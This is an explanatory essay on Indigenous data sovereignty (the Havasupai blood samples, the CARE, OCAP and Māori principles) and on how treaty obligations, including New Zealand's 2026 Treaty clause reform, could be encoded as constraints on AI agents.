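# Encoding Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Treaty Obligations as Constraints on AI Agents

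## Indigenous data sovereignty and what it asks of AI

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about its members, lands, culture and knowledge. The idea took its present form in Canada in 1998, when the committee behind a First Nations and Inuit health survey wrote down principles for handling such data. Networks of Indigenous scholars and community experts now work on it in North America, New Zealand, Australia, the Pacific and Scandinavia. In *Indigenous data sovereignty*, Tahu Kukutai (2023) gives an estimate of 476 million Indigenous people worldwide, but says the actual number is unknown because many governments do not identify Indigenous people separately in a census.

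*Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog et al., 2021) defines Indigenous data as information, in any format, that affects an Indigenous people, whether it concerns their environment, their individual members or the people as a collective. River surveys, hospital records and recordings of songs all qualify. Non-Indigenous institutions control most of this data, which makes it hard for Indigenous peoples to exercise their right to govern it.

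Indigenous data governance means the bodies, rules and procedures through which a people exercises its right to data sovereignty. For anyone building software, governance is the more useful of the two ideas, because a computer system can implement a right only by carrying out decisions that some body has made and written down.

"Data sovereignty" ordinarily means that data is subject to the law of the country where it is stored. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, contrasts this with Indigenous data sovereignty, under which data is subject to the law of the nation it came from. A company that moves its Māori customer records onto servers in New Zealand brings them under New Zealand law but may have done nothing to bring them under Māori law.

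### The Havasupai samples and the limits of privacy law

The Havasupai, who had about 650 registered members in 2010, live at the base of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) recounts how their tribal council authorised researchers from Arizona State University in May 1990 to test for a genetic link to the diabetes that was widespread in the tribe. The researchers took blood from about 100 people that June, found no link, and dropped the study in 1991 without telling the tribe. Blood collection went on until 1994. The university's researchers used the samples to study schizophrenia and inbreeding, and scientists elsewhere received DNA for work on kidney disease and ancient migration.

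The tribe found out in 2003, after Carletta Tilousi, a member, attended a dissertation presentation. A joint investigation then counted 23 publications that used the blood samples, 8 of them about diabetes. The Havasupai found the inbreeding papers demeaning and saw the migration papers as contradicting their own account of their history.

Accounts of the consent differ. Kabata writes that the researchers spoke only of diabetes and obtained no written informed consent. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native) reports that about 400 members signed a form allowing study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The second account is more favorable to the university. The form's wording might cover research on schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covers research on prehistoric migration.

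The tribe and 52 of the people who had given blood sued in 2004. According to Phoenix New Times' *Havasupai Tribe Win Nice Settlement From ASU In Scandalous Blood-Sample Case*, the suit alleged injury to the "cultural and religious privacy" of the tribe itself, as well as to the privacy of its members. A county court dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived it. In April 2010 the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a settlement that provided an apology, the return of the blood, and $700,000 for 41 individual plaintiffs. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a tribe has its own right to privacy. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that the case also left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for future and perhaps unrelated studies.

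Privacy law would not have settled either question, because it protects individuals rather than groups. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US federal rules on human research do not cover samples once they are no longer linked to identifiable individuals. Removing names does protect a person from exposure, but the samples are still labeled "Havasupai", and a published finding about inbreeding among 650 people reflects on all of them, including those who never gave blood and were never asked. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 also has no provisions for the rights of groups, as Royal Society Te Apārangi notes in *Mana Raraunga*.

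Advocates ask for collective consent, given by a people through its own institutions, in addition to individual consent, because one member cannot consent for the rest, however good the consent form is. They borrow the standard of free, prior and informed consent from Indigenous rights law. It requires that the people decide without coercion, before the work starts, and with full knowledge of what the work is. Kukutai explicitly extends this standard to later uses of the data "by humans and machines".

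The international text behind these claims is Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It affirms Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage ...". Its list of examples includes human and genetic resources, so it clearly covers Havasupai blood. The article does not use the word "data", but the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) make the connection by treating Indigenous data as the form in which heritage, knowledge and territory are recorded. This connection is more direct for a song archive than for a table of hospital admissions, where the claim relies more on the Declaration's provisions on self-government. The Declaration is not a treaty, and its force in each country depends on that country's law.

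### CARE, and how it differs from FAIR

The Alliance is an international group of Indigenous data networks. Its members and allies drafted the CARE principles at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, and the Alliance published them in September 2019. Each of the four principles has three sub-principles, coded C1 to E3.

Collective benefit means that data systems must let Indigenous peoples gain from the data. Governments and institutions should help Indigenous nations use and reuse data for their own development (C1). Data should improve service planning and give citizens a clearer view of the policies that affect them (C2). Any value created from the data should benefit the communities equitably (C3).

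Authority to control is the principle that bears most directly on AI. It starts from collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent (A1). Indigenous nations must have access to the data they need to govern, which the Alliance calls "data for governance" (A2). They also have the right to write their own protocols and lead decisions on stewardship and access, or "governance of data" (A3).

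Those who work with Indigenous data are responsible for building relationships of respect and trust with the Indigenous Peoples concerned, on terms those Peoples define (R1). They must also help develop skills, a data workforce and digital infrastructure (R2), and provide resources for data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews (R3). The Alliance wants evidence of all this to be openly available.

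The Ethics principle makes the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples the primary concern at every stage. Data should not stigmatise Indigenous peoples or describe them by what they lack, and the peoples themselves should assess benefit and harm (E1). Ethical processes address power imbalances and include representatives of the communities (E2). Governance must account for future uses, and the metadata (descriptive information attached to a file) should record where the data came from, its purpose, and any limits on secondary use (E3). If E3 had governed the Havasupai samples, a geneticist at another university would have received the DNA with a note limiting its use to diabetes research.

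CARE can require an AI system to grant access to data as well as refuse it. A system that locked every Indigenous record away from everyone, including the tribe's own health office, would breach principle A2 as surely as one that leaked the records. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues make a related point about researchers who leave Indigenous data aside because they are unsure how to handle it. They argue that this erases Indigenous peoples from whatever someone builds with the remaining data. Blanket refusal is therefore the wrong default for an AI developer, even though it is attractive because it takes little work and looks cautious.

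CARE was developed partly in response to FAIR, a 2016 standard for scientific data. FAIR data is findable (it has a unique identifier and a good description), accessible (the way to obtain it is clear), interoperable (it uses formats that other systems can read) and reusable (it has enough context for others to use it). *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed dataset satisfies the standard as long as the conditions of access are clearly defined, though people often take FAIR to mean open.

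FAIR describes properties of the data, while CARE concerns the people behind the data and the purpose of its use. A curator can check most of FAIR by examining the file and its description. Checking CARE requires finding out whom the data concerns, what they agreed to and who benefits. Data can satisfy one set of principles without the other. With an identifier, a standard format and a clear access procedure, the Havasupai DNA data would have been FAIR but still in breach of every part of CARE. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues describe tribal databases, some of them running on the content system Mukurtu, that follow the community's protocols closely but have too little metadata for FAIR. They want data to meet both sets of principles, and they think FAIR helps with CARE because well-documented data is easier to govern.

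Turning FAIR into criteria that institutions could use to score themselves took eight years, from 2012 to 2020. A CARE Data Maturity Model now exists too, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance refers data holders to it. The order of precedence matters more than the scoring. The Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) sets CARE as a minimum standard and puts a people's own framework first where one exists. A developer who encodes only CARE in an AI system therefore leaves out the framework that should take precedence wherever a people has its own.

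### OCAP and the Māori principles

OCAP is the oldest of the local frameworks. The letters stand for ownership, control, access and possession, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines each. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research and information management, including planning and finances. Access means that First Nations can get data about themselves wherever it is held, and can decide who else may. Possession is physical control of the data. The survey committee began with only the first three principles and added possession soon afterwards. The Centre calls possession the mechanism by which a community can assert and protect its ownership. Without it, a community must rely on whoever holds the data to keep their promises.

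The Centre describes OCAP as a response to the absence of any law or concept in Western society that recognises a community's rights in its information. It also says OCAP was motivated by the Havasupai study and by a study of the Nuu-chah-nulth people in British Columbia, whose blood a researcher took from one university to the next. That can only be loosely true, because the complaint predates these, its best-known examples. The principles date from 1998, and by Kabata's chronology the Nuu-chah-nulth learned of the other uses of their blood in 2000 and the Havasupai in 2003.

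OCAP belongs to First Nations. The Centre states that the principles are not "Indigenous" ones, so a system that applied them to Māori or Sámi data would be misusing them. Each First Nation may also interpret the principles in its own way, so there is no single OCAP rule set to encode.

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) sets out a separate Māori framework of six principles. It derives Māori rights in data from the inherent rights of Māori as an Indigenous people and from their relationships with land, water and the natural world. The Declaration and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown, recognise those rights but are not their source. The framework uses the terms iwi (a tribe or nation), hapū (one of the kin groups that make up an iwi) and tikanga (Māori law, custom and right practice).

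| Principle | English gloss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | Māori control Māori data from creation to reuse. Storage decisions must strengthen that control, with storage in New Zealand whenever possible. Māori have a right to data that supports self-government. |
| Whakapapa | Relationships (literally, genealogy) | Metadata gives the origin, purpose and context of collection and the parties involved. Categories put Māori needs first. Governance guards against future harm. |
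| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | Data holders balance individual rights against those of the group, and answer to the communities the data came from. |
| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | Māori benefit individually and collectively, build a data workforce, and keep up links with other Indigenous peoples. |
| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | Use upholds dignity and avoids analysis that stigmatises or blames. Free, prior and informed consent underpins collection and use; looser consent calls for stronger governance. |
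| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Storage and transfer keep Māori able to guard the data. Tikanga shapes access. Māori decide which data is tapu (restricted) and which is noa (open). |

Some of this is already close to being checkable by software. A program can check whether a file is stored on a server in New Zealand, or whether the metadata has an entry for purpose, but it cannot check in the same way whether an analysis blames Māori for their own ill health.

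The hardest line in the document, under whanaungatanga, is that in some contexts collective Māori rights "will prevail over those of individuals". Suppose a woman agrees to publish her genome but her hapū objects. A system built to satisfy the Privacy Act would find her consent and proceed. Under the Māori principles, the hapū's objection might prevail, but the document does not list the contexts in which it would. Kukutai identifies genomic data, tribal nation data and traditional knowledge as having a clear collective dimension. This narrows the question but does not answer it, and developers need an answer before their software receives such a request.

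### AI agents, and where a constraint can sit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking steps itself, such as searching, reading files, calling other software and sending messages. It is usually built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The model proposes steps, and the software around it carries them out and returns the results, repeating until the task is finished. The person who set the goal may see nothing until then.

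In the Havasupai case, every transfer passed through someone who could have asked what the tribe had agreed to, though none of them stopped it. Suppose a university gives an agent access to its storage and asks for everything it holds on diabetes in remote communities. The agent finds a folder of old genetic files that appears in no catalogue. This is plausible, since Brown and colleagues write that New Zealand universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, and so do not know how much there is. The agent then reads a published article that names the tribe behind the samples, and uses it to restore the group label that someone had removed from the files. Finally, it sends the combined table to an outside analysis service. The university's ordinary permissions may well allow each of these steps. The Havasupai learned of the reuse after thirteen years, and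 only because someone happened to attend a talk. With the agent, even the person who set the task might not know that the data had been reused.

An agent, however, can check a rule before it opens each file, and the software can log what it did. Busy researchers do neither reliably. But this only helps if there is a rule to check and the agent cannot skip it, which depends on where the rule is placed. The rule could go in five places. To compare them, imagine a hapū whose elders recorded interviews that are now in a university archive. The hapū allows the interviews to be used for teaching the language to its own members and forbids commercial use.

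Authority to control applies earliest to the training data, the material from which the model learns. The hapū decides whether the recordings go in at all. That decision is hard to reverse, because a trained model does not store the interviews as separate files that someone could later delete. Kukutai reports that Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that built its own speech-recognition system, has accused OpenAI of misappropriating Māori language data. That dispute is about training data, and it arose after the alleged misappropriation.

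Developers can also train a model further by rewarding some responses over others, so that it tends to ask about permission before it quotes an elder. For the hapū to have authority over this behaviour, its own people would have to write the examples, judge the answers, and be able to demand retraining when they change their minds. The training produces a tendency, which may fail in situations unlike the examples.

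A developer can also put the rule into the written instructions that a model receives at the start of a task. The hapū would write the passage on its interviews and could change it in an afternoon. This takes the least work of the five options, but it is one of the weakest because the model may misread the passage or give more weight to something else in its input.

Software around the model does not depend on the model's compliance. An access gate is a program that allows, refuses or refers each request before any data is released. If the hapū sets the gate's rules and holds the keys, a request for commercial use fails however the agent words it. Indigenous communities already use tools of this kind without AI. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, by Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, lists encryption, access limits, timed destruction of datasets and their keys, and metadata that carries permissions.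 An access gate cannot control copies of the data made before it was installed.

The last method is human approval, where the agent stops and waits for a person to decide. Authority to control means that this person answers to the hapū and that silence counts as a refusal. Approval by a university administrator would not qualify. Human approval suits requests that no rule covers, such as one from a member of the hapū who wants to use the interviews in a commercial film. It is slow, takes up someone's working time in the hapū, and requires the agent to know whom to ask. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues recognised this last need in 2021, when they called for Indigenous data in mixed datasets to carry a machine-readable record of its origin that also points to whoever can allow or refuse its use.

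## What treaties require, and whom they bind

Some Indigenous peoples have treaties with the state that now governs their land. These treaties can be a source of rules for AI systems, but many peoples have none. The Havasupai reservation began with a presidential order, and the tribe's complaint about its blood samples did not rest on a treaty. A treaty adds a promise by a particular government to a particular people, which courts can sometimes enforce. The historical treaties do not mention data, so what they require of a database or an AI agent depends on how people interpret them.

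### The two texts of 1840

Māori rangatira (chiefs) and William Hobson, acting for the British Crown, first signed the agreement at Waitangi on 6 February 1840. The missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated Hobson's English draft into Māori overnight. More than 500 rangatira eventually signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori text. The two texts differ on the most important points, so here "Te Tiriti o Waitangi" means the Māori text and "the Treaty of Waitangi" means the English one.

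| Article | The Treaty (English text) | Te Tiriti (Māori text) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | The chiefs give the Queen kāwanatanga, or government, over their lands |
| 2 | The Crown guarantees possession of lands, estates, forests, fisheries and other properties | The Crown guarantees tino rangatiratanga, or full chiefly authority, over lands, villages and all taonga (treasured things) |
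| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Māori receive protection and the same rights and duties as the people of England |

Kāwanatanga comes from kāwana, a Māori form of the English word "governor". Readers of the Māori Bible knew kāwana as Pontius Pilate's title. A declaration of independence that northern chiefs signed in 1835 used a stronger word, mana, for sovereign authority. Williams translated that document too, but he did not use mana in the 1840 treaty.

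The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that inquires into Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in 2014 that the rangatira who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in February 1840 did not cede sovereignty. In its view, they agreed to a governor with authority over British settlers and expected to deal with him as equals. The government at the time of the report replied that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question.

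Article 2 bears more directly on data. For the hapū whose elders' interviews are in a university archive, the argument under the English text starts with who possesses the tapes, which is the university, while under the Māori text it starts with whether the interviews are taonga. If they are, the hapū has authority over them regardless of who has the tapes or the server. A developer who loads only the English text into an AI agent therefore favours the university's side.

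### From the texts to principles

For most of New Zealand's history the courts would not enforce either text. In 1941 the Privy Council, then the country's highest court, held that nobody could sue on the Treaty unless Parliament had written it into a statute. Parliament later wrote the Treaty into many statutes, but usually by referring to its "principles", which avoided choosing between the two texts and left others to work out what the principles were.

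Under the Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975, the Waitangi Tribunal alone decides, for the purposes of its inquiries, what the Treaty means "as embodied in the two texts" and settles issues raised by the differences between them. With a few exceptions, its recommendations do not bind the Crown.

In 1987, the New Zealand government was about to transfer large areas of public land to new state-owned companies, under an Act that barred the Crown from acting inconsistently with the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi. The New Zealand Māori Council sued because land that had left Crown hands might no longer be available to settle claims. The Court of Appeal described the relationship between the Crown and Māori as akin to a partnership, in which each side must act reasonably and in good faith. It told the Crown to devise a system of safeguards before transferring the land. Like an access gate, the order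 blocked transfers until someone had checked whether Māori had a claim to the land.

The Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Tinihanga o Ngā Mātāpono* (2026) uses six principles: tino rangatiratanga, kāwanatanga and good government, partnership, active protection, equity, and redress. Active protection is probably the most demanding for anyone holding data. It obliges the Crown to take steps to protect Māori interests, not just avoid harming them. A ministry that refused improper requests for Māori records would still fall short if it had never identified which of its records were Māori.

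Many Māori critics object that treaty principles replace the words the rangatira signed with those of judges and officials. The principles also change as the Tribunal and the courts decide new cases. This helps with subjects nobody foresaw in 1840, such as data, but it means that any list of principles in a computer system will need revision.

### Mātauranga Māori and data

The Tribunal addressed knowledge most fully in *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, its 2011 report on Wai 262, a claim lodged in 1991 by six claimants from different iwi. The claimants argued that the Crown had failed to protect their authority over native plants and animals, and over mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) and the works that come from it. The Tribunal largely accepted that the law let outsiders use this knowledge without regard to its kaitiaki, the people with a duty to guard it. It proposed protection that varied with the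 work and the use, and did not recommend that kaitiaki own the knowledge outright.

A taonga work, in the Tribunal's scheme, is wholly an expression of mātauranga Māori. It invokes ancestral connections, and it has living kaitiaki. A carving of a named ancestor would qualify. A taonga-derived work takes its inspiration from such things and looks Māori, but has no such connections and no kaitiaki. A company logo with a generic spiral pattern is an example. The Tribunal recommended two kinds of protection:

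- Anyone could object to offensive or derogatory public use of taonga works, taonga-derived works or mātauranga Māori.
- Kaitiaki could block commercial use of taonga works and mātauranga Māori until the user had consulted them and, in some cases, obtained their consent. This would not extend to taonga-derived works.

An expert commission would decide, case by case, whether a use needed consultation or consent, and would keep a register of kaitiaki.

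The scheme suits AI better than its age might suggest. An image generator that produces a spiral border is in roughly the same position as the logo designer, while one that reproduces the carved ancestor is using a taonga work. Training is harder to classify, because a company that trains a commercial model on a thousand carvings has used all of them, even though the output may not resemble any. The Tribunal was writing before this was a practical problem, and its scheme was only a recommendation.

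Data came up more directly in Wai 2522, an inquiry into the trade agreement now called the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. The agreement's electronic commerce chapter generally requires member states to let businesses send data across borders, and bars them from making local servers a condition of doing business. Under Te Mana Raraunga's principles, Māori data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. The Crown pointed to the agreement's exceptions, one of which covers measures that favour Māori, including measures to fulfil Treaty obligations. In 2021 the Tribunal found that the risks to Māori were significant and that relying on exceptions fell short of active protection.

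The chapter does not apply to information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf, so the Crown can still require local storage of its own Māori records, including those it gives to a contractor. It has less freedom to impose the same rule on private companies, which build most AI models.

### How courts in the United States and Canada read treaties

North American courts have developed firmer rules for reading treaties. In *Jones v. Meehan* (1899), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty must be read as the Indian signatories would naturally have understood it, rather than by the technical legal meaning of its words. Courts resolve ambiguities in the tribe's favour because the United States wrote the treaties in its own language and usually had more bargaining power.

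Courts using this approach can find broad obligations in a few words. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right of "taking fish" at their accustomed places "in common with" the settlers. In 1974 a federal judge held that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the harvestable fish, although a literal reading might give tribal members only the right to fish on the same terms as everyone else. The Supreme Court largely upheld him in 1979. The tribes later argued that a right to fish means little if the state's road culverts stop salmon from reaching their spawning grounds. A federal appeals court agreed, and the order to repair the culverts stood after the Supreme Court split evenly in 2018.

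No treaty text mentions culverts, so a language model that looked for the word would wrongly report that the state owed nothing. Proposals for AI agents that follow treaties directly face the same difficulty, because the agent would also need the rules of interpretation, the historical record of what the signatories understood, and the later cases. A tribe could argue that the reasoning extends from fish to data about fish, since managing a fishery requires knowing how many fish there are. That argument is respectable, but it goes beyond what the fishing cases decided.

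Canadian courts also read historical treaties generously and resolve doubts in favour of the Indigenous signatories. They base this on the honour of the Crown, a doctrine that requires the Crown to act with integrity in its dealings with Indigenous peoples. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this doctrine requires the Crown to consult when it knows of a possible Aboriginal right, even an unproven one, and is considering an action that might harm it. The depth of consultation rises with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. Under the same rule, the operator of a data system would consult those with a possible claim to authority over a dataset, even if no court had confirmed the claim.

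Canada's modern treaties, negotiated since the 1970s, are long and detailed, and courts follow their wording more closely than that of older treaties. This makes them easier to turn into rules, though someone still has to check that the government carries them out. A federal bill, the *Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation Act*, would create an office to do this.

The countries differ most in how easily a legislature can undo a treaty right. Canada's constitution has protected existing treaty rights since 1982, so a government that infringes one must justify the infringement in court. The US Congress can override a treaty if it makes its intention clear. In New Zealand, the enforceable duty usually comes from a clause in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority in Parliament can amend.

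### Whom a treaty binds

A treaty binds its parties. The parties to Te Tiriti are Māori and the Crown, not AI companies. In *Haida Nation*, the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether a company shares the Crown's duty to consult. British Columbia had licensed the timber company Weyerhaeuser to log land that the Haida claimed, and a lower court held that the company also had a duty to consult. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Crown could ask a company to carry out parts of the consultation but remained legally responsible for it.

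Suppose copies of the hapū's interviews have reached a ministry, a university and an overseas AI company. The ministry is part of the Crown, so the Treaty relationship applies to it directly, although courts generally require a statute before they will enforce it. The university's duties come through legislation, chiefly the Education and Training Act 2020. The company has no Treaty duty to the hapū. Te Hiku Media's complaint against OpenAI faces the same obstacle if it relies on Te Tiriti alone.

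A Treaty obligation usually reaches a company in one of three ways. Parliament can pass a law that applies to everyone, a government agency can write conditions into its purchasing contracts, or the company can make an agreement directly with the iwi or hapū. In the second case, the obligation extends only as far as the contract's terms. If the agency does not enforce them, the hapū may be unable to do so unless the contract gives it that right. Voluntary promises by agencies, such as those in New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, do not bind a supplier unless a contract repeats them.

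Tikanga may become another source of obligations for private companies. In 2022 New Zealand's Supreme Court confirmed that tikanga can shape the common law, which applies to private parties as well as to the Crown. In 2024 it allowed a Māori landowner's climate claim against several large companies to go to trial, and said that tikanga might inform the result. It is unknown whether a court would extend this to a model trained on a hapū's recordings, but an AI company would be unwise to assume that it could not.

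### How the wording sets the strength of a duty

When Parliament does create a duty, much depends on the verb.

| Wording | What the decision-maker must do | Nearest equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Give effect to" | Implement the Treaty principles | A condition that must hold before the agent acts |
| "Have regard to" | Give them genuine thought, then decide | A question the agent must answer before it acts |
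| "Take into account" | Weigh them with other considerations, possibly giving them little weight | One factor in a score |

Courts have not consistently distinguished the second from the third, but both differ greatly from the first. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied the Conservation Act 1987, which uses "give effect to", to permits that the conservation department had granted to commercial tour operators on two islands near Auckland. An iwi trust objected that officials had wrongly ruled out giving preference to the iwi with ancestral ties to the islands. The court agreed and sent the decision back. Under "take into account", officials might have noted the iwi's interest and still granted the same permits.

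The form of the clause also matters. The Waitangi Tribunal distinguishes purpose, operative and descriptive provisions. A purpose provision states an Act's aims and helps people interpret the rest of it. One aim of the Environment Act 1986, for instance, is that "full and balanced account" be taken of several things, including the principles of the Treaty. An operative provision applies to decisions. The Energy Efficiency and Conservation Act 2000, for example, requires everyone exercising powers under it to take the principles into account. A descriptive provision spells out what the Crown will do to meet its responsibility. The Crown Pastoral Land Act 1998 requires the Crown to consult listed iwi on particular decisions, such as granting an easement over pastoral land.

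The descriptive form is the easiest for software to apply. A program can recognise that a file is an application for an easement, look up the iwi and hold the application until a consultation record exists, but it can do very little with a phrase like "full and balanced account". However, a list of steps protects only the interests its drafters considered. In a 2021 case about seabed mining, the Supreme Court read a descriptive clause broadly and said that it would not assume Parliament meant to limit Treaty principles unless the statute made that quite clear. A program that treated the listed steps as the whole duty could therefore get the law wrong.

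### The 2026 reform of Treaty clauses

New Zealand's government set out to change both the Treaty clauses in its legislation and the verbs they use. The plan dates from the National Party's November 2023 agreement with New Zealand First. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty* quotes the commitment to replace references to the principles with "specific words" or repeal them. Legislation connected to full and final Treaty settlements was exempt. According to the Equal Justice Project's *From “Give Effect” to “Take Into Account”*, the review began with 28 Acts and ended with 19.

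Officials gave the justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, four options for the treaty clauses, according to The Spinoff's *treaty clauses to be weakened repealed despite officials warning of significant risks*: keep them and review them gradually, clarify them through operational measures, specify exact actions or Māori interests, or remove them. Late in the process, Goldsmith added a fifth option, which was to make every duty no stronger than "take into account". Cabinet adopted it on 23 February 2026.

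The Equal Justice Project counts ten Acts in which the weaker wording would replace stronger wording, and seven references that would be removed entirely. Two of the ten Acts deal with data. The Data and Statistics Act 2022 governs how the government's statistician collects data and gives researchers access to it, and the Digital Identity Services Trust Framework Act 2023 governs services that let people prove who they are online. The Human Rights Commission's *What the Treaty clause review means for Māori and Aotearoa New Zealand* also lists data among the affected areas, and warns that people could feel the effects in "everyday systems" as well as in courts and Parliament.

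A Cabinet paper published by the Ministry of Justice also proposes using the same approach in future legislation, except where that would be inappropriate. If Parliament passed an AI law under this policy, the default standard in its Treaty clause would be "take into account".

Goldsmith argued that the reform would make the law more consistent. In the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026), he noted that Parliament had variously told decision-makers to "honour", "have regard to", "give effect to" or "take into account" the principles, and argued that success depends on "predictability in the law". The wording does vary, and anyone who has to write compliance software would welcome less variation. But the need for consistency doesn't determine which standard to choose. A critic quoted in 1News' *'Damaging effect'* (2026) pointed out that the government could have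 raised every clause to "give effect to", and said that it had instead set "a very low ceiling".

Claimants from Ngāti Hine, a northern Māori people, challenged the decision before the Tribunal on 21 April. The Crown opposed an urgent hearing, but the Tribunal granted one and sat on 2 and 3 June. Its report of 31 July covers 18 of the 19 Acts, because a separate inquiry had dealt with the education statute. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) found that Cabinet had breached the principles of good government and active protection by acting on a flawed rationale, without meaningfully engaging with Māori or having adequate information about the effects on them. It found that enacting the reforms would also breach the principles of equity and redress, and that doing so without designing them with Māori would breach the principle of partnership. It recommended that the Crown pause, and that no Treaty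 provision be repealed or downgraded.

The Tribunal said that ministers had promised more legal certainty, while most of the advice they received had predicted less. The Spinoff reports that Goldsmith accepted in his own Cabinet paper that removing references to the principles would probably create more uncertainty. That concession damages the government's argument more than the Tribunal's criticism does, since Goldsmith is the reform's sponsor. It is also plausible, because courts have spent decades working out what the existing clauses mean, and new wording would reopen some of those questions.

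The government did not change course. Te Ao Māori News reported that the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, still wanted "clarity and certainty", and that Goldsmith said the Tribunal tended to find fault with everything the government did. David Seymour, leader of the third coalition party, ACT, objected that the Tribunal was behaving like an alternative government. The Tribunal acknowledges that it cannot compel the Crown to do anything, and Seymour has a point that an elected government may change statutes. But the Tribunal found that the government had used that power in breach of promises to a treaty partner, and being elected does not rebut that finding. The Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, said his party would scrap the reform.

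Goldsmith told iwi leaders in May that the changes could not become law before the election, and confirmed this after the report came out. In August the iwi Ngāti Kahungunu started a national petition against weakening Treaty references, according to Tukaki's *Protect Te Tiriti* (2026), written for the Māori radio station Waatea. In mid-September, Tukaki's *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (2026) reported three new bills aimed at Treaty references. Parliament last sat on 23 September. More than 60 bills would lapse, according to News Wire's *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026), though a new Parliament can revive them. If events followed Goldsmith's timetable, the Data and Statistics Act still has its original Treaty clause.

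The election on 7 November left the reform's future open. The three governing parties won 65 of 130 seats in the final count, one short of a majority (Inquisitr, *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority*, 2026). They need the centrist Opportunity Party, which has seven. Luxon stayed on as caretaker prime minister and opened talks, which he said would take "as long as it takes" (Xinhua, *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock*, 2026). Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Manhire (2026), in *Who won the 2026 election?*, reported that Goldsmith was among the senior National MPs who lost their seats on the election-night count.

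In *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, Chapman (2026) wrote on 1 December that the bottom lines of New Zealand First, ACT and Opportunity in the coalition talks contradict one another in several places. New Zealand First and ACT had each announced plans to abolish the Tribunal. Te Pāti Māori, which is outside those talks, wants to make Te Tiriti binding on the Crown. A Treaty clause could therefore be repealed, made stronger than any current wording, or anything in between.

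### When the statute changes and the obligation does not

Suppose a public agency runs an AI agent that answers researchers' requests for linked health and tax records. The agency's governing Act uses the phrase "give effect to", so its lawyers write a rule that the agent must not release iwi-level data until a Māori panel has agreed. Parliament then changes the wording to "take into account", and the lawyers revise the rule. The agent now gives Māori interests a weight in its decision and records that it considered them. If that weight is too small to change any answer, the logs would still show that the agent considered Māori interests every time, so the loss of protection would be hard to see from outside.

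The rule could weaken even without an amendment. The Tribunal thought Cabinet had already signalled to the public service, through its decision, that the Treaty might count for less. An agency writing rules for an AI agent in 2026 might well adopt the lower standard early to avoid rewriting them later.

A statute that stops mentioning Te Tiriti removes a way to enforce the obligation in court, but from a Māori point of view the obligation itself has not changed. Te Mana Raraunga does not treat even Te Tiriti as the source of Māori rights in data, let alone a statute. The agency's lawyers would reply that an agency has only the powers and duties the law gives it. Both can be right, because an agency can owe something that a court will not order it to provide.

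The statute should therefore not be the rule's only source. The record behind the panel requirement can cite both the Act and an agreement with the iwi concerned. If the Act changes, the agreement still supports the requirement, and the agency has to go back to the iwi before relaxing it. "Take into account" is a minimum, and an agency or company can usually agree to do more. Such an agreement cannot authorise what a statute forbids, and a later Act could override it. But Parliament would have to do so openly, and changing a verb in another law would not be enough.

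## Who has the authority to set the rules

An agreement with an iwi protects a rule only if the person who signed for the iwi was entitled to sign. Before encoding a rule, a developer has to find the authority holder, meaning whoever may set conditions on a nation's data under that nation's own law. Several kinds of people can be mistaken for the authority holder.

The people whose data it is have given some groups a mandate to decide on particular subjects, and can withdraw it. Other groups only advise, usually at the invitation of a company or agency that is free to ignore them. A developer should listen to these advisers, who may know far more about data than the authority holder does, but their approval does not authorize access to a dataset.

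### The candidates and their claims

In the United States, tribal governments are the clearest candidates to set the rules. Morris, in *Defining and Putting into Practice Tribal Digital Sovereignty*, bases their authority on an inherent sovereignty that predates the US Constitution and that federal courts recognise. A tribe can pass a data code and enforce it in its own courts. It can also set rules for its own staff, as the Cherokee Nation did with an AI policy in 2025. According to the law blog Turtle Talk, tribes should go beyond staff policies and legislate on AI, and they also need contracts with vendors, who may be outside tribal jurisdiction. Morris adds that Indigenous peoples in other countries often lack this legal recognition.

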